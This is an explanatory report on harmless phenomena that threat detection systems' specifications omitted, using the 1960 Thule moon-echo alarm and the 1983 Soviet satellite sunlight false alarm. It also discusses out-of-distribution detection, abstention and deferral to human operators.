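# Harmless Inputs That the Designers of Threat Detection Systems Never Specified

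## What a threat detection system is built to recognise

A threat detection system uses sensors and software to determine whether a signal shows an attack, a weapon or a hostile object. Examples include satellites that detect missile launches, radars that detect drones, and cameras with software that detects guns. All such systems produce some false alarms, which are reports of a threat where there is none, whatever the cause.

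Many false alarms happen because a component fails or somebody throws the wrong switch. Others occur while the equipment works as its designers intended. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and in 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches. *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, by the MIT researcher Geoffrey Forden, distinguishes warning systems that malfunctioned from systems that misclassified benign events. In both the 1960 and 1983 cases the sensors detected something real, but the systems' specifications seem to have made no provision for it. A specification is the written account of what a system must do and the conditions in which it must do it. An unspecified benign input is a real, harmless phenomenon that the sensor can detect but the specification omits.

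How often this happens depends on what the machine measures. So does whether a machine, especially one that runs on AI, can recognise that an input lies outside what its designers built it for and hand the decision to somebody else.

### From a bright spot to an alarm

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes in detail how the American early-warning satellites of the Defense Support Program, in orbit since 1970, detect missiles. Each satellite carries an infrared telescope and spins once every 10 seconds, which sweeps a line of roughly 6,000 detector elements (pixels) across the visible face of the Earth. Each pixel records light from a patch of ground about a kilometre across, and only in narrow infrared bands near 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres, where water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb strongly. Sunlight reflected off low cloud or the sea has to cross the absorbing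 lower atmosphere twice, so little of it reaches the satellite. A missile becomes visible once it climbs above 10 to 15 kilometres.

A digital filter then removes the slowly varying part of the signal. If the remainder exceeds a preset threshold, the satellite transmits it to the ground, whether it is real or false. The next check compares the brightness of each patch with its brightness 10 seconds earlier and 10 seconds later. The system discards most natural glints because they move very little in that time, whereas most missiles move into another patch.

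The system compares the remaining signals with stored patterns. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described this as matching the infrared signature a satellite has just recorded with signatures previously recorded from Soviet missiles. An American patent, *Missile surveillance method and apparatus*, describes a processor that makes a similar comparison using templates. Engineers derive one template from known information about the missile and another from known information about the background, and the processor computes how strongly the incoming signal correlates with each.

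After that, people take over. In 1980 the main centre for this work was NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of missile attack on North America and controls its air defences. NORAD shared its results with three other American command posts. Duty officers at the four posts first held a "missile display conference" by telephone. If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president, but Hart and Goldwater noted that nobody had ever convened one. The whole sequence had to finish before the missiles landed, which would take about 30 minutes from the Soviet Union and possibly much less from submarines.

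Every automatic step in this chain measures resemblance: how bright the patch is, how fast it changes, whether it moves, and how well it matches an earlier missile. No step observes the cause of the light. A post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) makes the same point about a newer generation of satellites, whose pixels each cover perhaps half a kilometre. Each pixel adds up all the sunlight reflected by its patch, and the total can rise considerably if the sun, ground and satellite line up so that the surface acts as a mirror. The brightness value alone does not show whether the light came from the sun or from burning fuel. The patent's background template helps only with backgrounds that have already been recorded. A glint that nobody has measured is in neither template, so the processor can only report which of the two it resembles more.

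Designers have long known this, and their main answer is to add a second sensor that relies on different physics. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, while ground radars detect radio waves reflected from a solid object. Confirming a warning with two such sensors is called dual phenomenology. RAND, the American policy research institute, says that operators look for an event that resembles a launch on both satellite and radar, so they can screen out alarms that arise in only one of them. The test still relies on resemblance, but a harmless event is much less likely to pass it.

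### Requirements, conditions and examples

A specification names the threat and must also state where and when the system has to work. Engineers call these stated conditions the system's operational design domain. The term comes from automated driving, where it covers things like roads, weather and time of day, and the European aviation safety agency has adapted it for AI components in aircraft. Nobody expects such a list to be complete, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that it is impossible to list every conceivable driving situation.

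Learned models add a complication. Their behaviour comes from training examples, and an out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which the model was trained. It is tempting to treat "outside the design domain" and "out of distribution" as the same thing, but they come apart easily. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with software that reads traffic signs for a car sold in Europe:

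- A Chinese sign is outside the design domain. The designers never undertook to handle it.
- A rare European sign is inside the design domain, but only a handful of training pictures show it, so the model may never learn it.
- Another sign is inside the domain and in the training pictures, and the model still gets it wrong, because the engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score and those settings happened to sacrifice this sign.

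More pictures might help the system recognise a rare sign, and different training might help it recognise one that its current training sacrificed, but neither helps with a sign that nobody thought to specify.

The mismatch also runs the other way. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, worked with a public collection of 12,212 synthetic images meant for training software to find a runway from a landing aircraft. They checked each image against the stated design domain, in practice a cone of permitted positions and angles on the approach. Only 7,868 images, about 64 per cent, fell inside it. More than a third of the training data showed situations in which the system was never supposed to operate. (They removed those images before training.)

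Checking the stated conditions is not enough. In their test data, Dario and colleagues added artificial fog, blur and noise to images without changing the recorded position of the aircraft. A monitor that checks position and angle against the design domain cannot detect the difference. Similarly, a warning radar's site, season and settings can all be within their stated limits while its antenna receives an echo that the specification does not cover.

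To catch such inputs, engineers compute a novelty score, which measures how much an input differs from the training data or the design assumptions. Dario and colleagues used a very simple version. They measured four properties of every training image (brightness, colour saturation, entropy and the quantity of edges), estimated the usual range of each, and flagged any new image with an extreme value for at least one of them. An image of an unfamiliar object could pass all four tests if its brightness and texture were ordinary.

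### What happens to an input nobody foresaw

A hand-written rule applies the same conditions to an unforeseen input as to any other. If the rule requires a bright, moving signal that matches a stored signature, the system raises the alarm for any input that meets those conditions and ignores any input that fails one of them. The rule has no separate outcome for inputs its designers didn't plan for unless somebody writes one. But if clouds cause a false alarm, an engineer can read the rule afterwards and find the condition that let them pass as a threat. Dario and colleagues count this in favour of rule-based monitors, which engineers can verify and certify, but they observe that people mostly turn to learned models because they cannot write a full specification. Rule-based monitors are therefore least available where they would help most.

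A learned classifier has the same gap in a less visible form. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, start from the fact that ordinary models always return a prediction, however unlike the training data the input may be. With two labels, "threat" and "no threat", the classifier must choose one. The arithmetic makes this plain. A typical network computes a score for each label, $s_1$ for threat and $s_2$ for no threat, and converts them into a probability:

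$$p(\text{threat}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 11 and 8 give a 95 per cent probability of a threat, and so do scores of 1 and −2, even if the low scores mean that the input matched neither label well. The two probabilities always add up to one, so the system cannot assign any probability to "neither".

Some wireless networks identify devices by tiny quirks in their radio signals. *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025) points out that a classifier trained only on the legitimate devices will label an intruder as whichever legitimate device has the closest features, and so let it in. The research field that tries to fix this is called open-set recognition. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), its aim is to sort known inputs correctly while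 rejecting unknown ones, which is hard in large part because the range of possible unknown inputs is so big.

A threat detection system can score well even if its designers overlooked some harmless objects, because the tests may omit them too. In *Exo-atmospheric Discrimination of Thrust Termination Debris and Missile Segments*, Resch trained an early neural network to distinguish a missile's re-entry vehicle, the part that carries the warhead, from spent missile parts and debris. The network identified the vehicle in 97 per cent of cases. But the training and the tests both used simulated infrared signatures, so the figure doesn't measure how the network would handle any object that the simulation left out.

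### Faults, mistakes and decoys

An equipment fault, rather than an unspecified benign input from outside, caused two of the best-known American false alarms. On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bomber force, showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, many more. Bomber crews started their engines. Investigators blamed a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment, which had randomly put the digit 2 into routine test messages where the number of attacking missiles should have read zero. The same fault caused the second alarm three days later.

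The cause of the alarm on 9 November 1979 is less clear. Simulated data showing a mass Soviet attack appeared on live warning displays, and at least ten fighters took off before officers checked the satellites and radars and found nothing. Forden writes that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, as the Pentagon told reporters at the time. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, calls this a distortion in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). It says that test software had somehow passed into the live display, and that NORAD's commander was unsure whether the error was human, mechanical or both. "Operator error" is therefore a convenient but possibly wrong label for this alarm.

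A clearer example occurred on 6 March 1980, when a switch in the wrong position at a satellite ground station in Australia sent test data out as real. But the two memoranda in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) differ on whose mistake it was. One attributes it to the operator in Australia, and the other to an operator at Buckley, in Colorado, who gave the wrong order.

The two kinds of error need different remedies. In June 1980 the officers could see no missiles on the direct feeds from satellites and radars, and conclude that the numbers were wrong. That check does not work against sunlight on clouds, because the direct feed shows the bright spot too. The General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress, made much the same distinction in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). It called the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable, but wrote that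 "no system can be built to cover all exceptions" when discussing false launch reports from a radar that had misread a real object.

Decoys fall outside this report's category of harmless inputs. A decoy is a real object and may be physically harmless, but unlike a cloud, it is designed by an adversary to mislead the sensor and can be redesigned when the defence improves. Hendrickx and colleagues group deliberately misleading examples with situations missing from the training set, broken sensors, and gradual change in the world as reasons an input may differ from the training data. That grouping is reasonable for a statistician, since a single novelty score might flag any of them, but anyone deciding what to do next needs to know which one it is.

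### Missed attacks, false alarms and declining to answer

Raising the detection threshold lets fewer harmless signals through, but it also makes the system miss more faint or unusual missiles. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the system had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming its operators with irrelevant detections, and they called the balance "a continuing problem". The choice of infrared band involves a similar trade-off. According to Forden and colleagues, the bands that suppress reflected sunlight also hide a missile until it has climbed out of the lower atmosphere, which delays detection by about one minute in a flight of 25 to 30 minutes.

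Better measurement can improve both sides of the trade-off at once. Another post on Arms Control Wonk argues for having at least two satellites watch every point on Earth, partly because a narrow band removes most of the reflected sunlight but not all of it. However, no threshold can account for a phenomenon that nobody measured. Engineers estimate a false alarm rate from the backgrounds they have on record, and the estimate may not hold for others.

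The alternative is to let the system abstain, which means giving no classification of an input. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two grounds for abstaining. One is ambiguity, where the input lies in a region in which the model cannot reliably tell the labels apart. The other is novelty, where the input is too unlike anything in the training data. Clouds that closely match a missile signature may be neither ambiguous nor novel, which is a reason for caution about relying on abstention.

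A system defers when it abstains and passes the decision to a person or another system. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, treats abstention as the special case of deferral with a single expert and a constant cost. With several experts, the cost can vary with the input and with who receives it, and the formal rules for choosing are based on those costs. In missile warning, abstaining without telling anyone has the same effect as reporting that there is no attack.

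Deferral also requires a person who is free to doubt the machine. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a minute-by-minute reconstruction, puts NORAD's assessment that the data were false at 2.40 a.m. Nine minutes later the duty officer at the Pentagon still escalated the incident to a threat assessment conference, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. Hart and Goldwater accepted the explanation that the escalation was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. According to the reconstruction, that explanation is much too generous, and the operators' checklists had no entry for distrusting the display. Until then, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had been instructed to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's figures with data directly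 from the sensors.

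## The moon over Greenland, 1960

In October 1960 the new American missile warning network had one working site, and that site had been in service for five days.

The network was the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, or BMEWS, and the site was near Thule, on the west coast of Greenland. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history from the US Air Force's Air Defense Command, describes four fixed antennas, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Together they covered an arc of 160 degrees over northern Europe and north central Asia. Each antenna sent out two flat fans of radar pulses, one tilted 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees. A missile bound for North America would climb through the lower fan and then the upper, and a computer would use the echoes to estimate its path and where it would land. The Air Force also wanted a steerable tracking radar that could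 follow a single object and help rule out false alarms, but money was short, and work on Thule's tracker only began that October.

The Air Force's requirement of November 1957 called for a system that would reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena, according to Ray's summary, which doesn't mention the moon.

Moon echoes were already known, however. Trexler (1958), in *Lunar Radio Echoes*, reported six years of experiments in which the US Naval Research Laboratory bounced radar signals off the moon at frequencies from 30 to 3,000 megahertz. Thule transmitted within that range, at around 425 megahertz, but transmitters had become more powerful. ODDR&E's *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* (1961), a Pentagon review dated six months after the alarm, notes that an echo from the moon had seemed remarkable a few years earlier, but that such echoes were now strong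 and numerous enough to be a nuisance. The designers had not specified the moon as a harmless input, but someone who had read both Trexler's paper and the radar's power rating could have done so.

### The alarm and the people who doubted it

*The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, an Institute for Defense Analyses study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives the event only a few sentences. On 5 October, moon echoes appeared in one of the Thule radar fans and were mistaken for a possible missile threat. The computer predicted no impact points, NORAD and Strategic Air Command both treated the alarm as false, and an investigation later traced it to the moon. Ray adds that the alarm reached level five, the highest at the time, in NORAD's operations centre in Colorado. He also attributes the staff's disbelief to the lack of impact predictions.

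The strength of that reason depends on a point where the two histories disagree. Wainstein and colleagues mention a single fan, while Ray says the moon entered the lower fan and then, after 20 minutes, the upper one. According to ARMSNET's *AN/FPS-50*, an entry on this radar in an online equipment database, the trajectory computations depended on the upper fan. If the echoes came only from the lower fan, the missing impact points are weak evidence, because a real missile would also lack them at first. If the echoes came from both fans, the computer had the data it needed to calculate a path and still produced no impact point, which is a much better reason for doubt.

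(Ray's 20 minutes is a bit odd. At Thule's latitude the moon climbs at most 3.5 degrees an hour, so it should need about an hour to get from one fan to the other, or perhaps 40 minutes if one allows for the depth of the beams. A missile would take a few minutes, so either figure rules one out.)

The names and dialogue come from weaker sources. *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular retelling from Today I Found Out, identifies the officer in charge at NORAD as Colonel Robert Gould. In its account, Gould couldn't reach his commander, who was on an aircraft, so he telephoned the deputy commander, Air Marshal Roy Slemon of the Royal Canadian Air Force. Slemon noticed the missing impact points, and also that the radar was reporting far more missiles than American intelligence believed the Soviet Union had. He then asked NORAD's chief of intelligence, Brigadier General Harris Hull,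 where Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, and Slemon reasoned that the Soviet Union would not launch a massive attack on the United States with its leader there.

The retelling contains clear mistakes. It puts the command post inside Cheyenne Mountain, whereas Ray places it in a windowless three-storey building at Ent Air Force Base. It also has Slemon puzzled that the sister stations in Alaska and Yorkshire could not confirm the contact, although neither station was working yet. Given these mistakes, the conversation with Hull needs a better source before anyone relies on it heavily, and neither official history mentions it. The reasoning holds up well, because Khrushchev's whereabouts did not depend on the radar, so a stray echo in Greenland could not have corrupted that evidence. His location partly served as the independent check that a second sensor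 would have provided, but only because he happened to be abroad.

Another reason for doubt was that the equipment was new. According to Ray, the contractor, RCA, had not finished calibrating and testing the site, which did not qualify even for manual operation until 31 December.

None of these grounds for doubt depended on knowing what the radar had picked up, which was identified separately. Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of the engineer Brainerd Holmes, describes a telephone call that got him out of bed at home in New Jersey. He worked out from a description of the signals that the pulses had hit the rising moon. The profile also says that the giant radars "worked up to every specification", but the specifications had not accounted for the moon.

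### How the moon came to look close

The moon is roughly 70 times farther away than anything the radar could correctly measure. The arithmetic below, reconstructed from published figures, shows how its echo could still appear at missile range.

A pulse radar finds distance by timing the echo. At 27 pulses a second a new pulse leaves every 37 milliseconds. If the radar times each echo from the most recent pulse, it can place an object without ambiguity only out to

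$$R_{\max} = \frac{c}{2f} = \frac{299{,}792}{2 \times 27} \approx 5{,}551.7 \text{ km}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light in kilometres per second and $f$ is the number of pulses per second. An echo from farther away comes back after the next pulse has left, so it looks like a prompt echo of that later pulse from something much nearer. At the moon's mean distance of 384,400 km the round trip takes 2.56 seconds, and by then 69 more pulses have gone out. The radar would therefore place the moon at

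$$384{,}400 - 69 \times 5{,}551.7 \approx 1{,}330 \text{ km}$$

The 1,330 km figure is only an illustration, because small changes in the true distance can change it greatly. Trexler found that, at 198 megahertz, more than half of the echo's energy returns within 50 microseconds of its leading edge, so most of it comes from a shallow cap on the moon's near side. That surface is 1,737 km closer than the moon's centre, and measuring to it instead gives an apparent distance of about 5,150 km. The moon's distance also varies over a month by some 40,000 km, more than seven times the radar's unambiguous range, so the false distance could have been almost any value within that range. Today I Found Out reports 3,500 km, which is possible, but this calculation can't confirm it.

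The pulse rate is the least certain input. The figure of 27 pulses a second, each lasting 2 milliseconds, comes from ARMSNET, an equipment database and not much of an authority, but it fits two other figures. The radar's stated coverage is about 3,000 nautical miles (5,556 km), almost exactly the limit that 27 pulses a second would impose. Ray also gives the tracking radar later built at Thule a peak power of 10 megawatts and an average of 540 kilowatts, so it transmitted 5.4 per cent of the time, which with 2-millisecond pulses again means 27 a second. That was a different radar with the same peak power and frequency band, so its figures support the pulse rate but don't prove it.

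### What a consistency check would have caught

The system measured more than distance. Gene McManus, a technician who worked at Thule, says in his memoir of the site, *BMEWS* (McManus 1996), that the angles, speeds and Doppler readings did not fit the computer's model of a real threat. (Doppler readings are changes in the echo's frequency that show how fast an object is approaching.) He says the volume of returns overwhelmed the system anyway. McManus arrived with the tracking radar's crew, so he was probably not there in October 1960 and must have heard the story from colleagues. But he knew the equipment, and his claim is important because it means the system already had the information it needed to reject the moon.

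Calculation supports his claim, at least for Doppler. Ray's figures for a Soviet missile, 5,000 miles or more in 33 to 46 minutes, imply an average speed of 3 to 4 km a second. The moon at moonrise approaches Thule at about 100 metres a second, mainly because the Earth's rotation carries the radar towards it. At 425 megahertz, an object approaching at 4 km a second shifts the echo by about 11,000 hertz, and the moon shifts it by about 300. A 2-millisecond pulse is long enough to separate frequencies roughly 500 hertz apart, so the radar could have distinguished a missile from the moon using a single echo, without tracking either over time.

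Other tests would have worked as well. If the operators had raised the pulse rate from 27 to 28 a second, the echo from a missile 1,330 km away would have stayed where it was on the display, while the moon's, on the same mean-distance arithmetic, would have jumped to about 4,300 km. More crudely, they could have switched the transmitter off. Echoes from anything within missile range would have stopped within 37 milliseconds, while the moon's would have kept arriving for another two and a half seconds.

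Time's profile says that the moon's reflections showed up exactly as those of much nearer missiles might have. That is a fair description of a position display, but it can't be right for speed, on which McManus is the better source.

The system did run a crude consistency check, since the computer looked for an impact point and found none. But the alarm apparently went to level five without waiting for that result, and people had to notice the contradiction themselves. It would have been better to report the strong echo together with the fact that no missile path fit it. Automatically discarding every such echo would have been risky. Wainstein and colleagues point out that low-angle missiles or weapons in orbit could get past BMEWS, and a program that discarded everything outside its model might discard one of those.

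This kind of check would have ruled out a missile but would not have identified the moon as the source. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith later made the incident a standard example of a program that does what its designers intended, but whose designers had an incomplete model of the world.

### Disputed numbers

Neither official history gives the number of missiles the radar reported. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* gives dozens, Today I Found Out gives nearly 1,000, and McManus gives thousands of threat warnings. The figures may differ partly because they count different things. The moon would have taken at least 17 minutes to climb through a beam one degree deep, and the beams swept back and forth every few seconds, so the radar could have hit it hundreds of times. If the system treated every hit as a new object, it would soon have reported a very large attack.

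The thousands of separate warnings that McManus describes probably did not reach Colorado. NORAD's history for the first half of 1961 dates fully automatic operation at Thule to 31 January of that year, nearly four months after the alarm, and Ray writes that the data links to Colorado were not complete until December. When the Alaskan station was at the same early stage, staff read the warnings off its computer, passed them on by voice or teletype, and entered them in NORAD's display by hand. Thule may have worked the same way in October.

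The best-known number in the story is also the hardest to trace. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, says that the radar reported a massive Soviet attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". He gives no source for the figure, and neither official history includes it. Ray gives only level five. Today I Found Out describes that level as near-certainty, so the percentage may have started as someone's explanation of what the top of the scale meant.

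The 99.9 per cent figure cannot have been a measured probability. Suppose, pessimistically, that the chance of a Soviet attack on any given day was 1 in 10,000, and that the radar would certainly detect one. For an alarm to mean 99.9 per cent certainty, false alarms would have to be about a thousand times rarer than attacks, or one in roughly 27,000 years. Thule produced a false alarm in its first week. False alarms had also been common in a 1958 test of the DEW Line, the older chain of Arctic radars that watched for bombers. One type of radar raised some 9,750 alarms, and Wainstein and colleagues report that only 14 per cent were genuine. The suspected causes of the false ones included cloud formations and ice. If the Thule system did attach near-certainty to its report, that certainty could only have been relative to the causes its designers had listed.

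The alert level causes similar confusion. Gulf News, citing the Union of Concerned Scientists, writes that the report put NORAD on its maximum alert. The "level five" in Ray's account seems to describe the warning, not the readiness of any forces, and he adds that the staff treated the warning as false.

### How near it came to war

Accounts of the mood differ, as Wright acknowledges. In some, the officers calmly check the system, and in others there is near panic. Time describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on the runways. McManus says that the doors of Cheyenne Mountain stayed shut for several hours while analysts looked for the cause. This must be wrong, because NORAD was still working from its building at Ent and did not expect to have its hardened centre at Cheyenne Mountain until about 1963. The National Security Archive, which published the pages of the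 Institute for Defense Analyses study on the incident, concludes that people quickly understood the report to be false.

The official version is more credible than Time's. It came from people inside the defence establishment, which is a reason for some caution, but they had access to classified records, and the two histories agree on the main points. Time's version may still be partly true. Bombers routinely stood ready on runways in those years, and a reporter could easily have presented that as a crisis.

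Wright discusses the incident alongside land-based missiles that can be launched within minutes and can't be recalled, but in 1960 the American deterrent rested mainly on bombers. Wainstein and colleagues explain that a warning from BMEWS allowed Strategic Air Command to get its aircraft off the ground before the first warheads landed, without committing them to attack. If everyone had believed the false warning, the next step would probably have been a mass take-off followed by a recall. That would have been dangerous, particularly if Soviet radars had detected it, but well short of a nuclear launch.

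Wright's stronger point is that people might have reacted differently to the same echo during a crisis. One incident can't show how often such alarms occur. It also can't show how often people would recognize them as false, because in this case the apparent attack was absurdly large, there were no impact points and the Soviet leader was in Manhattan. The incident does show that a working warning system gave its highest alarm for a harmless object that scientists had been studying by radar for years.

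### The Moon Gater

RCA's engineers had a remedy within weeks, according to Wright. Wainstein and colleagues call it improved gating, a way of filtering out unwanted signals, and Ray says only that it kept moon echoes from reaching the computer. McManus says the device, which the staff called the Moon Gater, changed the receivers' frequency every second and a half. Operators turned it on when they expected the moon to rise in one of the radar's sectors.

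McManus mentions only the receivers, but missile echoes would have vanished too unless the transmitted frequency moved in step, so presumably it did. An echo from the moon, 2.56 seconds old, then arrives after at least one change of frequency and finds the receiver tuned to something else. An echo from a missile is at most 37 milliseconds old and nearly always finds the receiver where the pulse left it. The loss is about 2.5 per cent of echoes at the very edge of the radar's range, and less closer in. (Two alternating frequencies would not have been enough. At that interval about 70 per cent of moon echoes would arrive after two changes, with the receiver back on the original frequency. Either RCA used three or more, or McManus remembered the interval slightly wrong.)

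The repair left the receivers somewhat out of tune while the Gater was on, and the control-room lights that marked a component as marginal routinely turned yellow.

The repair also dealt only with the moon, and it worked because astronomers can predict moonrise. Thule's next false alarms came from electrical interference at the site. Ray blames signal generators that technicians used for maintenance and vehicles driving near the antennas. Because these alarms appeared in only one fan, NORAD's staff did not take them very seriously. The engineers fitted suppressors to the vehicles and moved the generators into screened rooms.

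Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms in both fans at Thule and at the station in Alaska once it was running. Like the moon, they were real objects that the radar had detected correctly, and there were more of them every year. The Moon Gater could not filter them out, because a satellite's echo returns as quickly as a missile's. Engineers installed a separate modification for them at both sites in July 1961.

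## Sunlight on clouds over Montana, 1983

Unlike Thule's engineers, who had made no provision for the moon, the designers of the first Soviet warning satellites considered sunlight on clouds and chose an unusual viewing angle partly to keep it out of the detectors. Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, their system still reported sunlight on clouds as an American missile attack.

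The alarm sounded at Serpukhov-15, a control centre about 70 km south-west of Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command that night. The display showed one launch, then another, and eventually five. Less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, and Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, had feared an American first strike for years.

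### A view along the Earth's edge

Petrov's centre controlled the satellite system Oko (Russian for "eye"), which had entered full service only in 1982. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes satellites with a telescope mirror about 50 cm across and detectors that could detect a burning rocket motor against black space but not against the Earth. Smaller telescopes probably gave the operators a wide view in infrared and visible light as an extra check. Unlike the American satellites, Oko's satellites sent essentially all their raw data to the ground, where computers sorted it.

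A satellite of this kind had to sit low in the sky as viewed from the missile fields, so that a rising missile would appear just above the Earth's edge. The Soviet Union got this view from Molniya orbits, long ellipses that take their name from a series of communications satellites. An Oko satellite came within about 600 km of the Earth, climbed to 39,700 km, and went round twice a day. Near the top it moved slowly and had a suitable view of the American fields for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage took at least four satellites. The plan called for nine, and Podvig's list of launches and lifetimes suggests that about seven were working in September 1983. (Forden and colleagues put the top of the orbit at 32,000 km, but a satellite in an orbit that small would go round in under ten hours, and they give the period as 12.)

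Clouds were only one reason for this choice. Podvig (1994), in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, doubts that crude detectors were the main reason. When the Soviet leadership approved the system in 1973, the country had been flying Molniya satellites since 1965 but had not yet put anything into geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one spot on the equator.

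The glancing view did have a real advantage against clouds, though, and Podvig gives the geometry. Take the moment when the missile's motor burns out, and let $\alpha$ be the satellite's angle above the horizon as measured from the missile. A line from the satellite through the missile clears the cloud tops and runs on into empty space if $\alpha$ is below the value at which

$$\cos\alpha = \frac{R + h_{\text{cloud}}}{R + h_{\text{burnout}}}$$

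where $R$ is the Earth's radius, 6,378 km, and the two $h$ terms are heights above the ground. With cloud tops at 10 km and burnout at 200 km, the limit is about 14 degrees. (Podvig works with 12 to 15.) On this reasoning the detector receives no light from the clouds at all. Forden describes a more modest benefit, which is that light from clouds or snow near the Earth's edge crosses a longer stretch of absorbing air.

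Both arguments are weaker for higher clouds, because a cloud above 10 km can stick up into the line of sight and lies above most of the air that would have dimmed it. The aim also had to be very precise, because from the top of the orbit an error of a hundredth of a degree moves the line of sight by about 8 km at the Earth's edge, most of the height of a tall cloud.

### How the sunlight got through

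Forden and colleagues reconstructed what probably happened. Cosmos 1382, the satellite on duty, was near the top of its orbit, with northern Europe in darkness below it. They say that a line drawn from the satellite to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, and on into space would have met the sun just as the alarm went off. Their explanation has four steps:

1. The sun was beyond the missile field, so its light was already travelling roughly towards the satellite.
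2. Scattered clouds lay high above Malmstrom, over most of the absorbing air.
3. Clouds usually scatter light in every direction. In this alignment they acted more like mirrors and sent many times the usual amount towards the satellite.
4. The system registered a bright infrared source where a missile might appear. Then other clouds began to reflect, and it reported those as further launches.

The season matters because the sun's bearing at sunset changes through the year. At the latitude of the missile fields, according to Podvig, the sun sets at a bearing of about 305 degrees in June and 235 in December, so near the equinox it sets almost due west. The satellite's orbit is timed to the stars rather than the sun, so it also reaches its station roughly four minutes earlier each day. The sun is therefore opposite the satellite only at certain hours on certain dates.

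The reported time does not fit this picture well. Moscow was ten hours ahead of Montana that week, so shortly after midnight in Moscow was shortly after 2 p.m. at Malmstrom, when the sun was roughly 40 degrees above the horizon and about five hours from setting. A satellite close to the horizon can line up with the missile field and the sun only if the sun is also close to the horizon. Treating the clouds as level mirrors doesn't help, because they would reflect the sunlight upward at the same 40 degrees, too steeply to reach the satellite. Either the published time is wrong, or the clouds reflected the light less neatly than the description implies.

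Forden and colleagues call the cloud explanation a guess and their own account speculation, and they cite no weather record for Malmstrom. However, Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, relays a Washington Post report that a later investigation traced the alarm to sunlight reflected off cloud tops. An article in the AI Incident Database names Cosmos 1382 as the satellite. Sunlight on clouds is therefore probably the right cause, but the exact geometry, a perfect line through Malmstrom, is a reconstruction by outsiders and may need correcting.

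### What the designers had foreseen

Forden writes that it is hard to know whether the effect was completely unexpected. This may have been the first such alignment since the system became operational.

The designers seem to have thought quite carefully about the sun. According to Podvig, an important reason for spreading the satellites over nine orbital planes was to let several of them observe the same area at once, so that direct sunlight or reflections off clouds would be less likely to blind them all. He cites no Soviet document for this, so he may have inferred it from the layout. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list published by GlobalSecurity.org, also records Soviet radar warnings in April 1980 and December 1982 that came from the sun's radio noise.

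Sunlight off clouds can blind a detector to real missiles, but it can also make the detector report missiles that do not exist, as happened on Petrov's display. It's easy to plan for blindness and overlook these false alarms.

If the specification had listed "sunlight reflected from clouds" as a harmless input, the designers could have marked it as handled, because the low viewing angle was their remedy. That angle worked against ordinary, scattered reflections, but in a rare alignment it made the glare worse. Designers can foresee a type of disturbance and still miss the one geometry that defeats their precaution. To find it, somebody would have had to search for the dates, hours and cloud heights at which the low angle failed.

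Podvig writes that people later blamed software that could not properly handle sun reflections. If so, the program apparently ran as written but had no adequate rule for this kind of light. Without the Soviet specification, outsiders cannot tell whether the omission was in that document or only in the code.

### Petrov's reasons

Petrov gave several reasons for deciding that the alarm was false. The best known is the number of missiles. His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, and he reasoned that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles."

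The small number of missiles gave Petrov a good reason to rule out a disarming first strike, the attack he had trained for. This reasoning also fits the purpose of the system, which had to detect a large attack and, as Podvig explains, was not required to detect isolated launches. But any real attack would also begin with one missile on the display, so the number meant little until it had stopped rising. The argument is even weaker against an accidental launch or a small opening salvo aimed at the Soviet leadership. A case study by Chatham House, the London policy institute, notes that Andropov feared such a decapitating strike.

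Petrov also distrusted the system because it was new and had flaws. Of the first 13 Oko satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days, and another satellite had failed six weeks before the alarm. These failures aren't strong evidence that a working satellite would report false launches, because a dead satellite sends no reports at all. Petrov's knowledge of the software is more relevant. According to Chatham House, he was an engineer by background and had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. General distrust is still risky, since an officer who discounts every report from a new system will also discount a true one.

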